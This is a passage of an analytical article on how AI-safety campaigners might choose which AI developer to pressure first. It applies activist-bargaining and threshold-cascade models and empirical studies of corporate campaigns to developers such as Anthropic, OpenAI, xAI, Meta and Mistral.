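# Target selection and race-to-the-top cascades among AI developers

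## The choice of target and the developers to choose from

Corporate campaigning on AI safety is the attempt by outsiders, such as charities, investors and protest groups, to change how AI companies build and release their models. A few developers make the most capable models, and they differ a good deal in how carefully they test their models, guard them against theft and decide when to release them. Target selection is the choice of which developer to press first, which a group has to make when it has the money and staff for only one serious campaign.

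One plan is to start with the developer that cares most about its reputation, which will probably agree sooner than the others and with less effort from the campaigners. Once it adopts the practice they want, its rivals can no longer say that the practice is impossible or ruinous, and the campaigners can hold them to the same standard. The plan's value depends almost entirely on whether the rivals follow. If they don't, the campaign has improved a company that was probably among the more careful ones already, and may have slowed it down a little relative to them.

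The other plan is to target the developers with the weakest practices, such as xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. These developers have more to fix, and one careless company might be enough to cause a disaster. Even a safety test that careful developers already run adds protection when a careless one adopts it. But a company may have weak practices because criticism does not bother it, in which case the group could use up all its resources without changing anything.

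### Terms for campaigns and their effects

A *corporate campaign* is organised outside pressure on a named company to change a practice. It pairs a demand with a threat of harm, such as lost customers or a lawsuit, or a promise of reward, such as public praise. The campaigners want a *concession*, which is a change of practice, or a public pledge to change, that the company makes under pressure. A pledge costs a company much less than a change does and is easier to take back.

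A *soft target* is a company that is likely to concede when pressed, and a *hard target* is one that is unlikely to. A *leader* is a developer whose safety practices are among the best in the industry, and a *laggard* is one whose practices are among the worst, however capable their models are. Two developers at opposite ends of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine developers, show that a leader can be a hard target and a laggard a soft one.

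Mistral, a French developer, came last in the July 2026 edition with an F. Yet in May 2024 it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments secured from companies at a summit in Seoul. So a low-ranked developer can be easy to persuade, at least when governments make the request and ask only for a signature.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, received the highest grade, a C+. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came near certain red lines. A group that wanted Anthropic to restore its old pledge would be asking the best-graded developer to reverse a recent and deliberate decision, and should expect strong resistance. How soft a target a company is therefore depends on what the group demands as well as on the company.

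A company is *matching* when it adopts or drops a practice because a competitor did. Matching can be upward or downward. The Future of Life Institute notes that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models, joining xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. This may be downward matching, but the order of events doesn't prove it, because defence ministries were offering work to the whole industry and each company could have changed its mind independently.

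A *cascade* is a run of adoptions in which each one makes the next more likely, so the later companies must act partly because the earlier ones did. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments on one day, but that alone is not evidence of a cascade, because two governments had been collecting the signatures. A *race to the top* is competition in which companies improve a practice to avoid looking worse than their rivals. If every developer copies a rival's testing policy and then leaves it alone, there has been a cascade but not a race to the top, which requires some developers to write a stricter policy than the one they copied.

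### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Developers are easiest to compare by their *safety frameworks*, their published policies on how they test models for severe risks and which safeguards they apply at each capability level. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023.

In a typical framework, the developer names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help people with little training make a biological weapon. For each ability it sets a threshold, the level at which ordinary precautions are no longer enough. It then tests its models, usually before release and often during training, to see how close they are to each threshold. When a model reaches one, the developer must have stronger protections in place to keep thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and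 to keep users from getting dangerous help from it. Most frameworks also describe conditions under which the developer will hold back a release or stop development.

Under OpenAI's framework as of December 2025, for example, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI must then have working safeguards before it releases the model. The "Critical" level includes models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

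METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks for nine elements in the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all nine, and xAI's had six. xAI's framework lacked conditions for halting development, a schedule for its tests and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it. It also introduced its thresholds and procedures as ones that xAI "may utilize". Counting elements is a crude measure, though. Meta ties with Anthropic on the count, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who looked at quality, gave Meta's framework a C- and Anthropic's a B-. A campaign that demands only "a framework" can therefore get one that changes very little.

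Only a few developers had a framework before the Seoul commitments, in which many promised one. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, among the sixteen original signatories. Four more companies joined later. DeepSeek and Alibaba, the other Chinese developers in the Future of Life Institute's ranking, were not among the sixteen.

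Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework, focused on severe risks, before the next summit, which France was to host in early 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out what the companies had to do:

- assess the risks of their most advanced models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples;
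- say how they would keep risks below those thresholds and, in the extreme, not develop or release a model at all if they could not;
- assign responsibility and resources for all this inside the company;
- report publicly on how they were carrying it out, and explain what part outsiders such as governments and academics had in checking it.

The companies also affirmed existing good practices, including attacking their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), protecting unreleased weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

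The commitments are a weak constraint on a company that would rather not comply. They were voluntary, with no inspector and no penalty. Each company chose its own thresholds and could change its approach later if it publicly explained why. It could also withhold details if releasing them would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. Ten of the sixteen original signatories appear in METR's list of companies with a framework a year and a half later. Mistral and Zhipu are among the six that do not.

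The commitments are more useful to campaigners than that record suggests. All five of the big American developers signed, so a group pressing xAI or Meta can ask the company to do what it said it would do, without having to persuade it of a new principle. California has since gone further with SB 53, a law that requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The dispute is now mostly about what the framework must contain rather than whether these companies should have one.

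### The developers in December 2026

Who owns a company and who pays it are a first guide to what might influence it, though a company can be exposed to a threat and still ignore it. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the other two columns, and covers the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's ranking.

| Developer | Owner and listing status | Main customers | What outsiders can threaten |
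|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Listed since November 2026 | Businesses above all; also individual subscribers | Business contracts, recruitment, its name for safety, its share price |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Private, under a nonprofit foundation, with Microsoft as a large shareholder; plans to list in 2027 | Individual subscribers, businesses, advertisers | Subscriptions, advertising, fundraising, the planned listing |
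| Google DeepMind (Gemini) | Part of Alphabet, a listed company | Google's users, advertisers and cloud customers | Cloud contracts, the goodwill of its researchers, trouble with regulators |
| Meta | Listed; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Users of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, with advertisers paying | Advertising, lawsuits, trouble with regulators |
| xAI (Grok) | Division of SpaceX, listed since June 2026; Elon Musk controls it | Users of Grok and X, advertisers on X, a growing number of businesses | Business partnerships, advertising, trouble with regulators, SpaceX's share price |
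| Alibaba Cloud (Qwen) | Part of Alibaba Group, listed in New York and Hong Kong | Businesses renting computing power, mostly in China | Foreign customers and investors |
| Z.ai (GLM) | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Chinese businesses and public bodies, programmers abroad | Foreign sales, investors |
| DeepSeek | Private; grew out of its founder's hedge fund | Users of its free app, programmers | Very little from abroad, apart from bans on the app |
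| Mistral | Private; the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML is a large shareholder | European businesses and governments | Public contracts, trouble with European regulators |

Anthropic and OpenAI are exposed to campaigns in different ways. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees, now dominates the market for business customers and raised $81 billion when it listed. Business customers are few enough for a campaign to approach one by one, and many have compliance departments that ask suppliers awkward questions. OpenAI's hundreds of millions of chatbot users are much harder to organise.

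OpenAI's weak point at the moment is money. It filed confidential papers for a listing in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in early December the company was still private and struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. A company seeking investors has good reason to avoid a scandal, but also to refuse any concession that would reduce its sales. With a reported $130 billion on its balance sheet, OpenAI is hardly desperate. It is not obvious which incentive is stronger.

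Google DeepMind's and Meta's AI models are part of very large advertising businesses, so a boycott of the models alone would barely affect the companies' accounts. Both parent companies are publicly traded, but outside shareholders have little control because the founders hold most of the votes. A campaign could still put pressure on them through the share price, since investors may ask questions when it falls.

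xAI has changed both its owner and its name this year. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. It officially became SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. Then in October Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump had called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence", a change that Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, covered. Later that month the name in use was SpaceX Super Intelligence, going by Eastmoney's *SpaceX SI发布官方Grok合作伙伴网络* (2026). xAI remains the handiest name for it, and the one under which the Future of Life Institute grades it.

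The new owner matters more than the new names. SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June. Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026) explains that funds tracking MSCI's share indexes had to buy the stock within ten trading days, whether or not their investors wanted it. Because these funds have to hold the stock, they can't threaten to sell it, which is one of the usual threats against a listed company.

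However, xAI now wants business customers. In July it launched a model for coding and office work with Cursor, a maker of programming tools that SpaceX was about to acquire (Peers, *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*). The partner network that Eastmoney reported in October includes the chipmaker Nvidia, the data company Databricks and the investment firm Bain Capital. Those firms have their own customers and reputations, so a campaign that could not pressure xAI directly might do so through them.

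The Chinese developers are the hardest for a Western group to reach. All three release open models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer, so a foreign company that objects to DeepSeek can stop using its models without costing it anything. American officials have accused leading Chinese developers of military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny, and a foreign campaign against either company could easily look like part of that dispute. Mistral is easier to reach because its customers include European governments, but it has shown little embarrassment at coming last. It told the news agency AFP that the ranking does not suit its approach to developing models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

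## Estimating which developer will concede and which will follow

Besides knowing what each developer stands to lose, a group needs to estimate how much to ask for and whether other developers will follow once one gives in. Economists have modelled the first problem as a bargain between an activist and a company, and sociologists have modelled the second as a chain of decisions in which the participants watch one another. These models were not designed for AI developers, and some of their assumptions apply poorly to them.

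### The demand, the reward and the threat

Most later theory on corporate campaigns builds on *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007). In its model, an activist makes one company a take-it-or-leave-it offer consisting of a demand, a reward and a threat. A *responsive* company chooses whichever option costs it less, while a *recalcitrant* company refuses whatever the terms. The activist can't tell which kind it is facing, and assigns probability p to the company being responsive.

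Write x₀ for the company's present practice, x for the practice demanded, r and h for what the reward and the harm are worth to the company, and π for its profit, which falls as its practice improves. A responsive company concedes if

π(x) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h

The left side is the company's profit after conceding, plus the reward r, and the right side is its profit if it carries on as before and suffers the harm h. So the activist can demand an improvement that costs the company as much as r + h, and has no reason to demand less.

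Pressure costs the activist something too. It pays for the reward only if the company concedes, and for the harm only if the company refuses. If v is the value it puts on the company's practice, and c and g are the costs of reward and harm, its expected gain over doing nothing is

G = p[v(x) − v(x₀) − c(r)] − (1 − p)g(h)

When no offer makes G positive, the activist leaves the company alone.

To get definite answers, Baron and Diermeier assume that each unit of improvement is worth γ to the activist and costs the company η. The reward costs the activist αr² and the harm βh², so each further bit of pressure costs more than the last. The largest improvement that a responsive company will accept is then (r + h)/η. Putting this into G and setting its derivatives with respect to r and h to zero gives the best campaign:

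r = γ / (2ηα)

h = pγ / (2ηβ(1 − p))

x − x₀ = (r + h) / η

The reward does not depend on p, because the activist gives it exactly when the company makes the improvement. The threat depends strongly on p. An activist rarely has to carry out a threat against a company that will probably give in, so it can make a large one.

Here is what the formulas give when γ, η, α and β all equal 1:

| Probability that the company is responsive | Improvement demanded | Reward | Harm threatened | Activist's cost if it carries out the harm | Expected net gain |
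|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.0625 |

In the first row, the activist has an 80% chance of getting an improvement worth 2.5, for which it gives 0.25 in rewards, and a 20% chance of spending 4.0 on harm and getting nothing. Its expected gain is 0.8 × 2.25 − 0.2 × 4.0 = 1.0. The soft target is worth sixteen times as much to the activist as the hard one in the last row, because it is four times as likely to respond and the activist asks it for four times as much.

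With α and β at 1, the gain simplifies to (γ/η)² × p/(4(1 − p)). Here p/(1 − p) is the odds that the company is responsive, which are 4 to 1 for the soft target and 1 to 4 for the hard one. Because the gain depends on the square of γ, the hard target is the better choice only if a unit of improvement there is worth more than four times as much as at the soft target. In general, the break-even factor is the square root of the ratio of the two odds. It falls to two if the hard target's p is 0.5 and rises to six if it is 0.1.

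Someone who wants to start with xAI can grant that it is much less likely to respond than Anthropic, but argue that each unit of improvement at xAI is worth five or ten times as much. That isn't unreasonable, since xAI has more to fix. But it is a claim about the value of particular safety practices, and the model can't show whether it is true.

The ratio γ/η matters as much as the choice of company. If a group finds an equally valuable demand that costs the developer half as much, the group's gain quadruples. Publishing existing test results costs a developer very little, while holding back a finished model for three months could cost it a great deal in lost sales. A developer might readily agree to the first demand and refuse the second outright.

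The sixteenfold advantage of the soft target is too generous in two ways, however. Part of it comes from spending more. The expected cost of the campaign is 1.0 in the first row and 0.0625 in the last, and in both cases the net gain equals the cost. A group that would spend the same amount in expectation on either company gets four times as much improvement from the soft one, not sixteen times. (The break-even factor is still four.)

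The threat is also hard to believe. An activist who expects to gain 1.0 from the whole campaign is threatening to spend 4.0 on punishment, and once the company has refused, the punishment only helps make the next threat credible. Baron and Diermeier find that an activist who runs repeated campaigns has a reason to follow through. But if p is high enough, the temptation to skip the punishment outweighs that reason, so companies that everyone expects to give in should face milder campaigns than the formula gives.

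Baron and Diermeier also expect activists to prefer threats to rewards, partly because harm discourages investment in the activity the activists dislike, whereas rewards alone can encourage it. This reasoning makes sense for a group that wants less logging, but it applies less well to a group that would rather see careful AI developers lead the field than careless ones. If such a group harms a careful developer, some of that developer's customers may switch to a careless one, and the group should count that as a drawback of the campaign.

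### Improving early to avoid a campaign

A company that expects a campaign might improve before anyone asks. In the soft-target example, the campaign is worth 1.0 to the activist, so an unprompted improvement of 1.0 would leave the activist equally well off. A responsive company expects to lose 2.0 from the campaign, because it would make an improvement that costs 2.5 and receive a reward of 0.5. Any early improvement between 1.0 and 2.0 is therefore better than a campaign for both the company and the activist.

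But the company has no guarantee that the activist will stop there. The company's improved practice becomes the new x₀, and in this example the best demand is always 2.5 above x₀, so the company has spent money and faces the same campaign as before. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and it can keep companies from improving early. It can also make them fight once a campaign begins. In Baron and Diermeier's model, even a responsive company fights unless the activist can promise not to raise its demands after winning, in which case the company concedes at once.

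Having several possible targets helps a campaign, because each company only has to make another look like a better target to avoid being chosen. Each therefore has a reason to improve a little more than its rivals, and Baron and Diermeier show that this race to the top can produce more total improvement than a campaign against a single company. They compare it to a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding less than the prize is worth to them. The companies' bids are their improvements, and the prize is being left alone.

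Chiroleu-Assouline and Lambert-Mogiliansky (2022), in *Radical Activism and Self-regulation*, fully modeled the auction for environmental groups that use civil disobedience, though their main result also covers lawful pressure. The activist threatens every company, invites each to offer a concession, and attacks the lowest bidders if their offers fall below a minimum set in advance. The other companies all make the same concession, and the activist leaves them alone.

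Suppose that four companies would lose 2, 5, 7 and 9 from an attack, that each knows only its own figure, and that the minimum is 4. If the activist can run only one attack, it attacks the company that offers 2. The other three each concede 2, just enough to match the lowest bid, for a total of 6. If the activist can run two attacks, it still attacks only that company, since the others all bid above the minimum. But matching the lowest bid no longer protects the others, so each has to concede the minimum of 4, for a total of 12. Being able to run a second attack doubles the total conceded, even though the activist never uses it.

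The group attacks the least vulnerable and most harmful companies, which concede nothing in the basic version of the model. This reverses the advice of the single-target model. The group attacks hard companies to frighten soft ones into conceding to avoid the same treatment. In AI, a group using this strategy would campaign noisily against a developer that will probably never concede and promise to spare any developer that adopts the practice. The campaign could succeed even if its target changed nothing, so the target's response would be the wrong measure of its success.

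It requires, though, an activist group that can punish any single company that refuses and that companies trust to keep its promise to those that agree. Rival groups would have to honour the promise too, and a developer that has satisfied one charity has no assurance that the next will leave it alone. The companies must also not band together. Baron and Diermeier note that a race to the top gives an industry a reason to act collectively, and nine AI developers could organise a joint refusal far more easily than nine hundred clothing firms. They might instead agree on a weak standard of their own. When activists pressed the American timber industry to adopt the Forest Stewardship Council's standard, it set up a rival scheme.

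The severity of the hold-up problem depends partly on how activists treat companies that have already improved, and some evidence suggests that they go easier on them. In *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, Baron, Neale and Rao (2016) ran an online experiment about internet privacy in which participants played two companies and two activists. One company had a basic privacy policy and the other had none. A cooperative activist could endorse one company and so shield it from a confrontational activist, who threatened a damaging hacking campaign. The confrontational activist spent less on campaigning against the company that already had a policy, and the cooperative activist chose that company more than half the time even though it offered less. However, the participants were volunteers playing roles, and real campaigners may be less forgiving towards a company they have studied for years.

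Amer and Bonardi (2023), in *Firms, activist attacks, and the forward-looking management of reputational risks*, point out that improving can soften an activist attack but can also make a company more conspicuous and so more likely to attract one. They predict that only companies in the middle of their industry improve before they are attacked, and they find this pattern among 350 large British firms. If AI developers behave the same way, the threat of a campaign would do little to make either the leaders or the laggards improve.

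### Soft companies that act tough

Campaigners have to estimate p from what a company says and does, and a soft company would like them to get it wrong. In Baron and Diermeier's model, each company is either hard or soft and sends a message to the activist. Soft companies sometimes talk tough, as hard ones always do.

Suppose that p is 0.8 for a soft company and 0.2 for a hard one, that the two types are equally common, and that half of the soft companies bluff. Tough talk then raises the probability that a company is hard from one half to two thirds, and the activist's estimate of p drops from 0.5 to 0.4. The activist's best campaign against a company that talks tough threatens a harm of only 0.33, compared with 2.0 for a company that has shown itself to be soft. Because bluffing reduces the threat so much, more soft companies would bluff. If they all did, the activist would learn nothing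 from tough talk, but soft companies would still face a threat of only 0.5.

Defiant statements are therefore weak evidence. When Mistral dismissed the Future of Life Institute's ranking as unsuited to its approach, it may have been indifferent or only wanted campaigners to think it was. Giving way is much stronger evidence, because in this model a hard company never sends the soft message. A campaigner would learn more from whether a developer has ever reversed a decision under pressure, and how much it lost by doing so, than from anything its executives say about critics.

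The same logic makes conceding risky. A developer that gives way in public reveals that pressure works on it, and can expect larger demands and harsher threats afterwards. This weakens a plan that begins with the most reputation-sensitive developer and hopes that others will copy it. If the others see that conceding led to a second campaign, they learn to refuse when they are first targeted. The group can prevent this only by leaving the developer alone for a while after it concedes, even if the group wants more.

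### Companies beyond the reach of a direct campaign

*Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* (Baron 2016) extends the theory to a whole market, with donors who fund activists and more companies than the activists can target. Companies must decide how far to improve before they know whether an activist will choose them. Many improve even though their risk is low, so the threat of activism may change more practice than actual campaigns do. The softest companies would have to improve the most to avoid being targeted, because activists expect to gain so much from them. Some of these companies accept the risk of a campaign and improve just enough to make it less likely to succeed. The presence of other potential targets lowers the risk for every company.

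The Future of Life Institute's ranking covers nine AI companies, and an American group could realistically press perhaps five of them, so each runs a substantial risk of being the next target. This should make a threat more effective than it would be in an industry with hundreds of firms.

Baron also finds that radical activists choose harder targets than moderate ones do, and the earlier example suggests why. Suppose that any campaign has a fixed cost of 0.1 for staff and research. A moderate group would gain only 0.0625 from the hard target, so it would not campaign there. A radical group that values each unit of improvement twice as much would gain four times as much, or 0.25, and would go ahead. It would still gain more from the soft target if it could choose freely, but if moderate groups are already working on the soft companies, the hard ones may be the best use of its money. AI safety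 has both moderate and radical groups, so they do not all need to press the same kind of developer first.

Some companies are too hard for any activist to move. In Baron's model, they ignore activism and maximise their profits. Activists can still reach some of them through their suppliers and distributors, if those firms are softer targets. For xAI, activists could target business partners such as Nvidia. The relevant p is then the partner's. The partner also has to matter to the developer, and a supplier of scarce chips has much more leverage than a consultancy that resells Grok. But a chipmaker with more orders than it can fill may care very little what campaigners think of one customer.

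### Rivalry between two companies

So far a company's competitors have mattered only as alternative targets, but they also sell to the same customers, and this can change which company an activist should press.

*Corporate Reputational Dynamics, Private Regulation, and Activist Pressure* (Abito, Besanko and Diermeier, 2016) begins with a single company whose reputation rises and falls over time. An activist tries to keep that reputation at a level where the company is eager to improve it. Activists are most likely to confront patient companies whose brands depend heavily on good conduct. Anthropic, which sells itself partly on safety, looks like such a company.

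The same three economists then added a second company to their analysis in the chapter *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* (2019). If the two companies are in different industries, the activist tends to press the one with the weaker reputation or the one that cares more about its reputation. They use this to explain campaigns against well-known consumer brands over harm that the brands' suppliers cause.

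When companies in the same industry compete only weakly, for instance because their products differ, the activist tends to press the company already inclined to do more, such as the more patient one or the one with the largest market share. When they compete strongly, as in commodity markets, it tends to press the one inclined to do less. A plausible reason is that when products are nearly identical, customers who leave the criticised company go straight to its competitor, so a campaign against the better company would reward the worse one.

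AI developers fall under both descriptions, depending on the customer. Programmers and businesses that pay for a model by usage can often switch to a competitor easily, so in that market the chapter's result favours pressing the laggard. But Meta and xAI also reach people through social networks that other developers can't copy, and few people would leave WhatsApp because they preferred another company's assistant. There the result favours pressing the leader. On this model, the case for starting with Anthropic, whose revenue comes mostly from businesses, is therefore weaker than the company's sensitivity to reputation alone would suggest.

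### Whether the others follow

None of these models describes what happens after the first company adopts a practice. The simplest model that does is in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978). It covers decisions with two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, where the advantages and disadvantages depend on how many others have joined. A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must join before that person does.

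Suppose five developers are deciding whether to adopt a safety practice, and their thresholds, the number of other adopters each needs to see first, are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first adopts unprompted, which is enough for the second, and each adoption then triggers the next until all five have adopted. If the second developer's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first would adopt, because no other developer would move after seeing a single adopter. That change raises the average threshold only from 2.0 to 2.2, but it reduces the number of adopters from five to one.

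Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others have. If these thresholds run from 0 to 99, everyone riots. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, only one person does. He warns that an observer would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens, although the two are almost identical. It is easy to make the same mistake about companies. If one developer adopts a practice and nobody follows, the others may be firmly against it, or they may all be waiting for one more developer to adopt it.

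The threshold model implies different targets from the bargaining models. In the stalled case, with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4, pressing the first developer achieves nothing because it adopts the practice anyway. Pressing any of the others brings the number of adopters to two, and the remaining three then follow. The best target is therefore the developer easiest to persuade among those that would not have adopted the practice on their own, which may well not be the one with the best reputation for safety.

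Leader-first campaigning works well if the thresholds are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, because no developer moves unprompted but one concession brings in all the others. If the thresholds are 1, 3, 3, 4 and 4, no one follows the same concession. And if one developer would never adopt the practice regardless of what the others did, a cascade can reach the other four and miss the company that worried the campaigners most.

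Outcomes in small groups also depend heavily on chance. Granovetter imagines crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. In just over half of them, either nobody riots or only one person does, because the crowd happens to lack the one or two people needed to start a riot. For five companies, each equally likely to have any threshold from 0 to 4, the chance that at most one acts is about 46%. One failed cascade in so small an industry is therefore weak evidence about the next attempt, which might involve a different practice or come after a change of chief executive.

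Several of the model's assumptions fit AI developers badly. The choice to adopt a practice is rarely yes or no. xAI and Anthropic both have safety frameworks, but xAI's is much thinner. When a practice can be adopted in degrees, a company can follow in name only and end the pressure on itself while giving up very little.

The simple model also gives every company equal influence. OpenAI probably cares more about what Anthropic and Google DeepMind do than about what Mistral does. Granovetter tried giving friends more weight than strangers and found that the full riot of 100 was extremely fragile. In most of the settings he tested, the most common outcome was a single rioter. The stalled crowd was much more stable and rarely grew beyond five or ten. A campaigner would therefore be very lucky to find a chain of five developers in which each is waiting for exactly one more to concede.

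In the model, everyone can also see what everyone else has done. This is roughly true of published frameworks, but not of how well a developer guards its model weights or how hard its testers try to draw out dangerous abilities. A company can't match a practice it can't see, so campaigners who want a practice to spread have a reason to demand that developers publish it as well as adopt it.

The simple version assumes that no company leaves after joining, but four leading AI developers have weakened or dropped pledges to pause. In the earlier example, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, suppose all five companies have joined and the first then withdraws. The fifth needs four others and now sees three, so it leaves. The fourth needs three and sees two, so it leaves too, followed by the third and the second. Granovetter calls this a reverse bandwagon. A practice that spread because companies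 copied one another can disappear the same way, and the developer that started it can do the most damage by giving it up.

The most doubtful assumption is that each adoption makes the next more attractive. This is reasonable for publishing a framework, because the last company without one looks bad. It is much less reasonable for delaying a release to finish safety tests. If four developers wait, the fifth can have the market to itself for a few weeks, and its reward for refusing grows with every competitor that agrees. In such cases, winning over the most willing developer could make the others harder to persuade.

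## What past campaigns show about targets and untargeted rivals

Researchers have tested parts of these theories on campaigns over pollution, sweatshops and similar issues. The bargaining models predict that activists prefer to target companies they expect to give in, while the threshold model leaves open whether other companies follow. None of the campaigns concerned AI, and most took place in industries with many more companies than AI has.

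### Whom activists choose

*Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (Lenox and Eesley, 2009) was one of the first statistical tests of how activists choose targets. It tests predictions from a simple model of a campaign against data on American environmental campaigns between 1988 and 2003. The data covered 552 campaigns against 273 firms, and smaller, less visible firms were less likely to be targets, as Breitinger and Bonardi (2016) report in *Private Politics Daily*. Lenox and Eesley also argue that activists prefer firms short of cash, because a rich firm can pay lawyers and publicists to resist.

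A good reputation also attracts activists. In *Good Firms, Good Targets*, King and McDonnell (2015) studied boycotts of American companies from 1990 to 2005 and found that a strong reputation and claims of social responsibility both make a boycott more likely. They argue that people expect more of such a company, so its lapses are more noticeable and more damaging, and that activists want the publicity that a well-regarded target brings.

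Amer and Bonardi describe a 1999 campaign by the human rights group Global Exchange to get coffee companies to buy fair trade beans. The group picked Starbucks because the company advertised itself as socially responsible. Starbucks managers knew that giving in could mark the company as an easy target for other groups, which is another instance of the hold-up problem.

Sociologists Tim Bartley and Curtis Child studied the anti-sweatshop movement using data on 151 firms from 1993 to 2000. Firms that were large, had prominent brands or had good reputations were more likely to be targets, according to Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014). A firm with all three characteristics was "nearly guaranteed" to be one. Nearly all major clothing brands used poorly supervised factories abroad, according to The Society Pages, but Nike became the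 symbol of the problem. Conduct may have played some part, though. Bartley told the Stanford Social Innovation Review he suspected that companies built around marketing a brand squeezed their suppliers harder than others did.

Activists seem to apply the same preferences well before a campaign begins. Breitinger and Bonardi examined 8,054 criticisms published in the media and online between 2006 and 2009 about 451 large multinationals, excluding boycotts and other organised actions. A company was more likely to attract criticism if it had higher sales, owned a top-ranked brand or belonged to the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of companies with good social and environmental records.

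Amer and Bonardi give the clearest figure for how much good conduct matters to whether activists target a company. They divided large British companies into thirds by environmental performance within each industry. Activists were 4.1 times as likely to attack a company in the top third as one in the bottom third, and 2.2 times as likely to attack one in the middle. But this only compares averages, and companies with better scores tended to be bigger, so size probably explains some of the gap.

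Some kinds of activists target poorly behaved companies more often. Breitinger and Bonardi cite a study by Rehbein, Waddock and Graves (2004) of 1,944 shareholder resolutions on labour and the environment at 600 American firms, in which firms with worse social performance received more resolutions. Investors who file resolutions have less need to target a well-known company than groups that depend on press coverage. In *Taking Aim*, McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) argue that activists are drawn to both the companies that have been most receptive to past challenges and those that have been most resistant. They examined this using activists' dealings with 300 large firms over fifteen years. If AI campaigners behave the same way, Anthropic and xAI will both get more attention than developers that fall between those extremes.

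These studies are poor evidence that well-regarded companies give in easily. Activists may target them for publicity, which a campaign can attract even if the company refuses every demand.

### Why success rates overstate the effect of pressure

Activists don't choose companies at random, so the share of past campaigns that succeeded is a bad guide to what would happen at any particular company. Suppose an industry has five soft companies, each with an 80% chance of conceding if pressed, and five hard ones, each with a 20% chance. If activists can roughly tell them apart and press four soft companies and one hard one, they can expect to win 68% of their campaigns, compared with 50% if they chose at random. A new group that sees the 68% and takes on a hard company would have only a 20% chance of winning.

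Some of those companies would have changed without a campaign. If half of the soft companies and a tenth of the hard ones would have adopted the practice anyway, pressure raises the chance of adoption by 30 percentage points at a soft company and 10 at a hard one. The average effect across the industry is then 20 points, less than a third of the success rate the activists could truthfully report.

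There is also a bias in the other direction, because a company that settles privately before a campaign starts may never appear in a dataset of campaigns. Breitinger and Bonardi point out that both sides have good reason to settle early, so the disputes that become public may disproportionately involve stubborn companies. It is hard to say which bias is larger, and the answer could differ between datasets.

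A better approach is to follow what companies do before and after a campaign and compare them with companies that faced no campaign. In *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing*, Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma (2026) used data on individual chemicals at individual plants and found that firms reduced their production-related emissions after activist investors targeted them, and that the air near their plants improved. Such detailed data let researchers compare a plant's emissions of a chemical with that plant's own earlier emissions, so lasting differences between clean and dirty plants don't distort the result. The three researchers also tested alternative explanations, but it is still difficult to rule out that the investors picked firms whose managers were already planning to clean up.

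A study's conclusions depend as much on what it counts as success as on which companies it compares. Hiatt, Grandy and Lee (2015), in *Organizational Responses to Public and Private Politics*, studied climate activism and American oil and gas firms from 1982 to 2010. Protests changed how the firms presented themselves in public, while congressional hearings changed what they did. Counting public statements as concessions would have made the protests look successful. The same mistake is easy to make with AI developers, because their safety frameworks can be as noncommittal as xAI's.

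### What companies do when activists press a rival

An untargeted company might improve because it fears being targeted next, or because a rival's concession persuades or embarrasses it. The plan to begin with the most reputation-sensitive developer relies mostly on its concession influencing rivals, but the best statistical evidence of spillover is about fear of being targeted.

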